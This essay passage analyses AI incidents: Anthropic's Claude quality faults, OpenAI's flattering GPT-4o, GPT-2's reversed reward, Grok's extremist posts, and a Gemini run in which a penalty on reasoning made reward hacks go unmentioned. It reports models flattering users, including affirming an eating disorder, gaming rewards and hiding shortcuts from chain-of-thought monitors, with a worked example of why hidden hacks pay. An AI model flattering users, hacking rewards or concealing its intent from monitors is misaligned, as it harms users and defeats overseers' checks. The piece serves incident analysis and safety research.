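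Average test scores are poor at revealing a fault like this. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude solves 80% of a benchmark's problems on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. At misrouting rates of 0.8% and 16%, both reported by Anthropic, the average score would fall by 0.16 and 3.2 percentage points respectively. For comparison, the standard error on a 500-problem benchmark is about 1.8 points. Anthropic's regular evaluations also didn't run continuously on the live system, so they could have missed the routing fault entirely. Anthropic also says Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When it does, a test that checks only the final answer would miss the bad token.

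Reading the bad conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can see what users write, especially if users haven't submitted it as feedback. The company also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic.

Many users instead suspected that Anthropic was saving money by quietly giving them a worse model. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic responding to similar earlier complaints by saying that the model file had not changed and that every server ran the same software. If Clinton was right, people can become convinced that a model has declined when nothing has changed. In 2025 the model file was again unchanged, but faults did make the answers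 worse. A rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether there is a fault or what kind of fault it is.

### How engineers isolated the faults

Engineers removed the faulty TPU configuration on 2 September and deployed corrected routing on 4 September. Differences between platforms support both diagnoses. The strange characters never appeared on Amazon's or Google's services, and misrouting was far rarer there. If the weights had caused the trouble, users of those services should have had the same problems.

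The compiler fault needed more work. After seeing its effects on Haiku 3.5, engineers reverted the new token-selection code for that model on 4 September. They then found that user reports about Opus 3 matched the same fault, and reverted the code there on 12 September. They also wrote a short program that reproduced the error on a TPU but gave the correct result on an ordinary processor. This result is very strong evidence, because only the hardware and the instructions compiled for it differed between the two runs.

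Investigators can't always reproduce a fault reliably, though. This one came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, so a clean rerun didn't prove that a model was unaffected. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but they reverted the code there as a precaution. Sonnet 4's recovery doesn't show whether this fault had affected it, because they also repaired the other two faults, which did affect it.

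Some outside engineers thought Anthropic should have caught the compiler fault earlier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known correct result. Hearn noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler fault only printed its outputs, and that the company planned to rely even more on evaluations. The criticism seems right, because a program can check that the most likely token is always among the candidates, even though nobody can write down the correct answer to every question a user might ask. Such a test would still have needed to try the batch sizes that triggered the fault.

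### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

The next wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, was mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to three changes in the software around the model. The company had quickly confirmed that its API was unaffected, which narrowed the search.

| In effect | Change | What happened | Kind of failure |
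|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | The setting worked as intended, but users wanted better answers more than faster ones | Specification: a deliberate product choice |
| 26 March to 10 April | Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour | The code kept clearing it on every later turn | Execution: a bug |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits added to the system prompt | Coding quality fell | Specification: an instruction with an unforeseen effect |

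The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it answers. At high effort it sometimes took so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained why in an in-product message. Anthropic now calls this the wrong trade-off. The software did what Anthropic had chosen, so there was no bug to fix, and the company corrected the problem by changing the default.

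The caching bug, by contrast, is an execution failure. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. That saving is gone once a session has been idle for an hour, so engineers decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Their code instead dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it had been doing, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast, because each shortened conversation no longer matched the cache.

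The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions, so finding the cause took more than a week. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) suspected that Anthropic had wanted to cut its own costs and was using delay as an excuse. Anthropic's motive matters for judging whether clearing the reasoning even once was a good idea, but it doesn't change the diagnosis of the bug, because the code departed from the design either way.

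Anthropic introduced the length limits because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The system prompt told Claude to write at most 25 words between *tool calls*, the points where it runs a command or opens a file, and to keep most final answers within 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, which could be chance, but the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so an instruction meant to shorten the text may also have removed some of the reasoning.

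### What outsiders could tell

A user who saw Thai characters in an English answer could reasonably suspect a malfunction, but most of the symptoms were less distinctive. A careless code edit might come from lower effort, lost reasoning, a length limit, a cheaper model, or an unlucky random choice of tokens. A user who concluded that Claude had got worse would be right in the first four cases and possibly mistaken in the last.

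The most thorough outside analysis, by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, used logs as well as answers. It covered 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports Laurenzo's finding that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing with much less preparation. Laurenzo linked this to the model reasoning less.

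Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, disputed part of that inference. Cherny explained on the forum Hacker News, under the username bcherny, that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users, so local session files might no longer contain it even though the model was still reasoning. This is a fair objection to using the logs to measure reasoning, but it doesn't explain the change in how Claude read and edited files. Cherny pointed to the lower default effort and to a February change that let the model decide how long to reason. Cherny didn't mention the caching bug in the post, so the first explanation from inside the company was incomplete too.

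InfoQ says the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes that Anthropic later gave. The dates match less well, because the decline Laurenzo reported began in late February, before the earliest of the three changes. In its April account, Anthropic doesn't discuss the February change that Cherny had mentioned. Either something else contributed or part of the early decline came from the missing log data.

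Outsiders could still test for some causes. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of sloppy work over two weeks even with effort set to maximum, which suggests that the lower default wasn't the only problem. Someone could also have given the same tasks to the same model through the API. Consistently better results there would have meant that the fault was probably in Claude Code rather than the model. Neither test would have distinguished a bug from a deliberate choice.

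Many users still suspected a deliberate choice after Anthropic published its explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports speculation that the company was rationing scarce computing power, and that Anthropic acknowledged demand had stretched its infrastructure. Anthropic's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models holds only if "models" excludes the settings it runs them with. The company lowered the default effort intentionally, and its own tests had shown that this caused a small loss of intelligence.

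Two months later Anthropic did weaken some answers on purpose. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes hidden limits on requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, which Anthropic estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. The company had disclosed the limits in a 319-page safety document but didn't notify users when they applied, so a user who received a weakened answer couldn't tell it from the result of a bug. After criticism Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Outsiders therefore can't dismiss suspicions of deliberate weakening as paranoia, although this case is not evidence that the earlier complaints had the same cause.

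Anthropic's engineers could find the cause of the decline much more easily than anyone outside, because they could change one piece of software while leaving the weights alone. This helped even in April, when the new length limits arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7. Users who disliked the results could have blamed either, but engineers could test the prompt with both the old model and the new one. They also didn't have to work out what Claude was aiming at, as they would later in the year when it took unintended actions on real websites. Their job would have been harder if training had caused the decline. In that case a developer can restore the previous weights, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o, but it can't delete one line from the new weights to find out which part of the training was responsible. It has to train again with something changed, which costs far more than reverting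 a prompt.

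## OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o, 2025

The decline in GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025, did come from training. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the new version wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

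The fault was what researchers call *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is wrong or bad for them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more serious example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the model was "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025).

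OpenAI published two explanations within days of each other. The shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes how the company trains, tests and releases its models. Together they show fairly clearly that OpenAI's training conflicted with its written rules, but they are much less clear about which change in the training was responsible.

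### How several rewards become one

To make an update, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. It fine-tunes this model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models, then applies reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals. These signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like the answer. The signals can conflict, so the result depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each one.

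The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that a user plans to put all their savings into a restaurant and asks for an opinion. One answer points out that the rent is too high for the expected sales, and the other calls the plan inspired. The combined score is a weighted average of two rewards.

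| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Combined, thumbs weight 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Combined, thumbs weight 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Combined, thumbs weight 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The ranking of the two answers reverses when the thumbs weight exceeds 0.375. The primary reward still gives the candid answer a higher score by the same margin, but that reward now carries less weight.

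Two changes can also cause the swap together when neither would alone. Suppose another part of the update raises the flattering answer's primary score from 0.5 to 0.6. Without the thumbs reward, the candid answer still wins, 0.8 to 0.6. With a thumbs weight of 0.3 and the old primary scores, it wins, 0.68 to 0.62. With both changes, it loses, 0.68 to 0.69. OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually is therefore quite plausible, and testing the changes one at a time could have missed the problem.

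Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and an idealised form of training that gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

π_base(y) · e^(β·r(y)),

where π_base is the model before this training, *r* is the reward and β is how hard training pushes towards it. Agreement with the false belief then increases exactly when the average of e^(β·r) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When β is small, this amounts to comparing average rewards. When it is large, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can decide the outcome even if corrections score better on average.

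They tested this on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then generated several new answers to each question and picked the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, flattery became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This is good evidence that the mechanism OpenAI describes exists, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in OpenAI's own rewards.

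### Wrong by the rules, right by the reward

Two weeks before the update, OpenAI had forbidden flattery in its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The section headed "Don't be sycophantic" tells the model to act like a firm sounding board when users ask for criticism of their work. By this standard, the new GPT-4o was an execution failure, because the rule was right and the model departed from it. But the model apparently did what the combined reward had encouraged in training, so if the reward is treated as the specification, the specification was faulty.

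The Model Spec and the reward could differ because agreement with the Spec was only one of several things OpenAI considered when choosing rewards. Training therefore weighed even a rule written as absolute against users' approval. OpenAI had also acknowledged in the Spec that its released models did not yet fully reflect it. The reward is the more useful standard for the repair, because the written rule needed no correction, whereas another round of training with the same reward would probably have produced another flattering model.

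The Model Spec has its own version of this distinction. It uses "execution errors" for mistakes by a model that has understood the task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, and "misaligned goals" for a model that pursues the wrong objective. A model that seeks approval fits the second category better. This differs from the verdict of execution failure above because OpenAI's categories depend on what the model was aiming at, while that verdict depends only on which statement the model departed from.

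The eating-disorder exchange can also be judged against the user's request, which was for affirmations, and the model gave them. Users can explicitly override OpenAI's default rule against sycophancy, so the rule may not forbid that answer. The stronger objection is that the request was harmful, and OpenAI treats harmful instructions as a separate risk that can require the model to refuse or take extra care.

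Shapira and colleagues would hesitate to call the reward a specification failure. They use that term for rewards that are supposed to check an objective fact, such as whether a program passes its tests. They argue that a reward learned from people's preferences is different, because a tilt towards agreement accurately reflects what those people preferred. That is a fair defence of the thumbs reward as a measurement of approval, but it doesn't apply to the combined reward, because OpenAI chose how much approval should count and says the result was not what it wanted.

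The evidence that the reward was wrong is still incomplete, because OpenAI published no scores from it. The reward might have favoured warmth only on the training prompts, where warmth did no harm, and the model might then have extended it to beliefs it should have challenged. That would be goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun. OpenAI could check this without new training by using the combined reward to score pairs of flattering and candid answers to the prompts that users complained about. Higher scores for the flattering answers would show that the reward was wrong, while higher scores for the candid ones would show that the model had learned behaviour the reward didn't favour.

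### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

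The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good. The testers' unease was vaguer, but they knew the Model Spec well and were judging the model partly against it.

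Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for tone found the version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management preferred HH because users came back more often. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

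This disagreement affects the diagnosis. If testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong, OpenAI missed a defect. If they named flattery and managers released the model anyway, the company accepted some flattery in exchange for a more popular product. The flattery would then be partly a deliberate choice, like Anthropic's decision to lower Claude Code's default effort.

### Which reruns would confirm the cause

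The rollback is good evidence that the update made the flattery worse, but it reversed every change at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. The Decoder reports that the earlier version also had sycophancy issues. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star, describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, before the update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So the April changes can explain an increase in flattery, but not all of the flattery.

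In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the combined changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, and use the case to argue for testing such hypotheses. The natural test is to rerun the training without the suspected changes.

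| Training run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The full update without the thumbs reward | Whether the flattery needed that reward |
| The previous recipe plus only the thumbs reward | Whether that reward was enough by itself |
| The full update with the primary reward's influence restored | Whether the loss of influence mattered more than the new signal |
| The full update without the memory changes, and again without the fresher data | Whether either one contributed |

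The three named changes can be included or left out in eight combinations, and OpenAI would need to train at least some of these more than once because training runs vary by chance. It reports no such runs in either of its accounts. It may already have had some of the models it needed, because it often tests adjustments separately before combining them. If it kept those models, it could have measured them with the sycophancy tests that it began adding to its release process after the rollback.

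Willison's (2025) blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which reuses OpenAI's title, compares OpenAI's longer account to a good outage postmortem. The comparison is fair to the account's description of how the release went wrong. But its diagnosis is weaker than the one in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, because Anthropic's engineers had reproduced the compiler fault directly.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta published the closest equivalent of the missing reruns in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which answers users would mark with a heart emoji, then made three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this reward: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and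 28% at 0.3. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

The answers became more cheerful, but the model also started saying goodbye too early, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and at the highest weight the model sometimes repeated it turn after turn. A company that relied only on users' reactions would have released this version, which was the least helpful of the three. Han and colleagues' experiment shows that changing one weight can make a model more popular and worse at the same time, and that a developer can run the comparison. Each training run took one or two days on 256 specialised chips. The experiment doesn't confirm OpenAI's explanation, because it measured tone and popularity rather than agreement with false beliefs.

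### Do people's preferences teach flattery?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three large collections of human judgements about pairs of answers. People's preferences leaned only slightly towards the more agreeable answer. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they prefer, the winner was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, with no difference in the rest.

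The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of agreement grew to 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study people's values in five countries. The amount of flattery in preference data therefore seems to depend heavily on whom a developer asks and how. Thumbs ratings are more like the Chatbot Arena votes, which fits OpenAI's suspicion.

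Other recent work suggests that much of the tendency is present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three open models on three tests of sycophancy after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. However, larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the example data, so some of the flattery may have come indirectly from people's preferences.

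Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far a model's own answer led the one that a user suggested:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

They used *push* to mean how much a suggestion reduces this gap. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap, so a model may rarely switch because its original gaps are large, not because it is especially resistant to flattery.

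Models trained only to predict text already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every version with later training abandoned it more often. In one model family, this happened most often after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In another, it became more common at every stage of training.

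The thumbs reward could still have been the cause in April 2025. These studies used fairly small models and examined how flattery builds up during training, whereas GPT-4o changed abruptly between two versions. A reward can also push a model into flattery even if most of the tendency came from elsewhere. But the findings make the other changes harder to dismiss. OpenAI's updates include fresh fine-tuning on example answers, some written by existing models, so the new data could have introduced flattery before the thumbs reward had any effect.

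### Newer models and the available fixes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 released models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. Developers can evidently get the rate very low, at least on this test, but many had not. The users were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often models do this in ordinary conversations.

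Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This supports OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. An investigator can therefore test for part of the problem easily by running the same model with its memory switched off.

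Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". This is a specification failure that anyone can find by reading the instructions. For 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, a small model trained to follow such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value.

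Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing such agreement. The method depends on software that reliably recognises agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. A model may also learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block releases over problems of behaviour and personality, even when A/B tests look good. This addresses the decision to release the flattering version, HH. OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but the effect of that depends on how it measures satisfaction. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts were also more likely to still be active a week or two later. If OpenAI counts people coming back as a sign of satisfaction, the new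 reward could favour flattery again, since people reportedly came back more often to HH.

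## Software faults that gave a model the wrong objective

OpenAI chose the reward that made GPT-4o flatter its users. In three other incidents, at OpenAI, xAI and Google, a mistake in ordinary software gave the model an objective nobody intended, and the model then largely did what that objective required. These were execution failures by the engineers, whose code departed from a sound plan, but specification failures for the model. The faults behind the 2025 complaints about Anthropic's models instead made the answers worse without changing the model's objective.

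### A reversed sign in GPT-2's training, 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train a language model on people's judgements of its writing. The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one task, the model continued an excerpt from a book for 24 tokens. Paid labellers saw four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores continuations by how much people would like them.

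A model can exploit such a score. In a trial with an automatic measure of positive sentiment as the reward and nothing to hold the model back, GPT-2 produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Here *x* is the excerpt, *y* is the continuation and *r* is the reward model's score. The original GPT-2 gives the continuation probability ρ(y|x), and the model in training gives it π(y|x). If training makes a continuation much more likely than it was under the original, the logarithm is large and the reward falls. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

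Ziegler and colleagues report that a bug introduced while reorganising their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model instead learned to write fluent text that would get the lowest possible ratings. Because the labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the excerpt it was given.

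It isn't obvious why a second flip should keep the text fluent. If both terms in the formula simply changed sign, the penalty would become a bonus for drifting, and the model would head for strings that the original GPT-2 found almost impossible. The explanation makes sense if the bug reversed the whole of R and also reversed the penalty inside it. The penalty's two reversals then cancel:

−[ r + β · log(π/ρ) ] = −r − β · log(π/ρ).

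Only *r* ends up with the wrong sign, and the pull towards natural language survives.

Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the best possible model under the correct objective, in which each continuation has a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β). Reversing the sign of *r* changes this to ρ(y|x) · e^(−r/β). Both expressions include the factor ρ, so text that the original model almost never wrote stays rare. The invented numbers below show the effect with β set to 0.3.

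| Continuation | Original probability | Reward *r* | After correct training | After training with *r* reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 2 | 99.7% | Under 0.01% |
| Neutral | 69.9% | 0 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | −3 | Under 0.01% | 96.9% |
| Gibberish | One in a trillion | −3 | Almost zero | About one in a billion |

Gibberish and explicit text had the same reward in this example, but only the explicit text was likely enough at the start of training to dominate the model's output.

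The labellers, the reward model and the training algorithm all worked correctly. If they had worked better, the result would have been worse, because training would have used a more accurate measure of what people disliked to produce more of it. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord that would let any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong.

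The output's fluency probably made the fault easier to diagnose. Many bugs could have produced gibberish, but a model that reliably writes exactly what the instructions rank lowest has almost certainly learned from a reversed score.

### Old instructions in Grok's prompt, 2025

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code upstream of the bot. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of instructions that xAI had retired, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot on X.

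An outdated instruction accidentally got into the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts, including extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that one of the responsible instructions began "You tell it like it is".

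xAI said the update had caused the system to "deviate from its intended behavior", which amounts to a verdict of execution failure. That is fair for the system as a whole, since the company had stopped using those instructions and its code loaded them anyway. But the model was following its prompt. An engineer who examined only the model and the text it received would have found a bad specification.

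xAI also blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, and this is only partly convincing. Musk had first told X users that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which puts some of the fault in the model. The two explanations are compatible. An instruction to be blunt, or to match the tone of a post, is not a request for antisemitism, and a model with firmer limits could have been blunt without it. The old instructions may well have triggered the posts, but Grok's training affected how far it went in following them. xAI could separate the two by giving the old prompt and the same posts to a different model. If that model stayed within bounds, better training would have been a second way to prevent the harm.

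Engineers can find which lines of the prompt caused the posts by removing one line at a time and comparing the replies, as Anthropic's engineers did with Claude Code's prompt. This test can mislead if two lines have the same effect, because removing either one changes nothing, so both look harmless. If two lines do harm only in combination, removing either one appears to fix the problem. Engineers also need to try removing lines together, and to repeat each trial because replies vary by chance.

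### A penalty that reached the reasoning, 2026

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers check it for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning, and use it to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought.

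*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes details of a training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Argon itself. During training, solution characteristics that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that were silent, meaning the model did not mention them in its reasoning, rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

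As a rough estimate, if the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, and those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. The model still acknowledged most of its hacks, but it used far fewer of the telltale words. Anyone who monitored the run by counting those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

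Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comes close to a counterfactual rerun, so it is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the model to mention hacks less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, because training that rewards passing tests can encourage hacking without any penalty on reasoning.

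A model might learn to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up. Suppose a solution scores 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if a detector catches a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, so it scores 0.4 on average, while a shortcut always passes. If the detector catches 90% of the shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning but only 30% of those it must find from the code alone, a mentioned shortcut averages 0.1 and an unmentioned one averages 0.7. Training then favours shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention. If the detector had never seen the reasoning, both kinds would average 0.7, so hiding a shortcut would bring no advantage. If it could catch 80% of shortcuts from the code alone, an unmentioned shortcut would average only 0.2, and training would favour honest attempts.

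Google's case is less clear-cut than the GPT-2 one. GPT-2's reversed reward favored explicit text, and the model produced it. Google's misplaced penalty still discouraged shortcuts, and a model that solved every problem honestly would have avoided it altogether. But the bug also let the model avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut it took.

### Written reasoning as evidence

When a model does something harmful, reading its reasoning is often the quickest way to tell a bad aim from a mistake. In research published in 2025, OpenAI found that reasoning models often stated their intentions plainly, in phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second language model could flag such statements. OpenAI also found that models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving if developers supervise the reasoning strongly and directly.

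After training of this kind, a model's written statement that it is about to cheat is still strong evidence, because the penalty discouraged such statements, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of honesty than before. For example, suppose a fifth of a model's solutions are hacks and honest solutions never mention hacking. A solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking then has about a 3% chance of being a hack with Google's starting figure for silent hacks, and about an 8% chance with the final figure.

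Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward during training and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood warns that people might see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude from its reasoning that the behavior was unintentional. An investigator would then record an execution failure when the model had a bad aim. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on readable reasoning, and that Redwood doesn't consider these incidents typical of the company's care in its safety work.

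Investigators should therefore find out whether any reward or penalty during training could have depended on the model's reasoning. Even if none could, the reasoning may be unreliable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that in two settings, BigMath and Lean4, the reasoning became harder to monitor even though the reward covered only the task. When the researchers also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor, hacking grew more slowly, but the model learned to hide its hacking as it learned to hack. A different reward, based on how much information the reasoning and the output share, kept the monitor accurate. It also prevented hacking on BigMath and substantially reduced it on Lean4. Training pressure on the reasoning is therefore not always harmful, but penalizing the model when a monitor catches it seems to be a poor way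 to apply that pressure.

*Monitoring Monitorability* lists accidental pressure among several reasons that written reasoning may become less informative. Others are length penalties, which encourage a model to compress its reasoning, and a tendency for larger models to depend less on written reasoning. A model may also be good at controlling what it writes. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

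An investigator can check whether the model's written reasoning affected its answer. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) points to experiments that distinguish reasoning the answer depends on from reasoning that is merely visible. For example, researchers can alter a step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, that step is poor evidence of why the model answered as it did. Such a test can't recover a motive the model never wrote down, so investigators also need to examine what the model did.

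### Does the bug settle the label?

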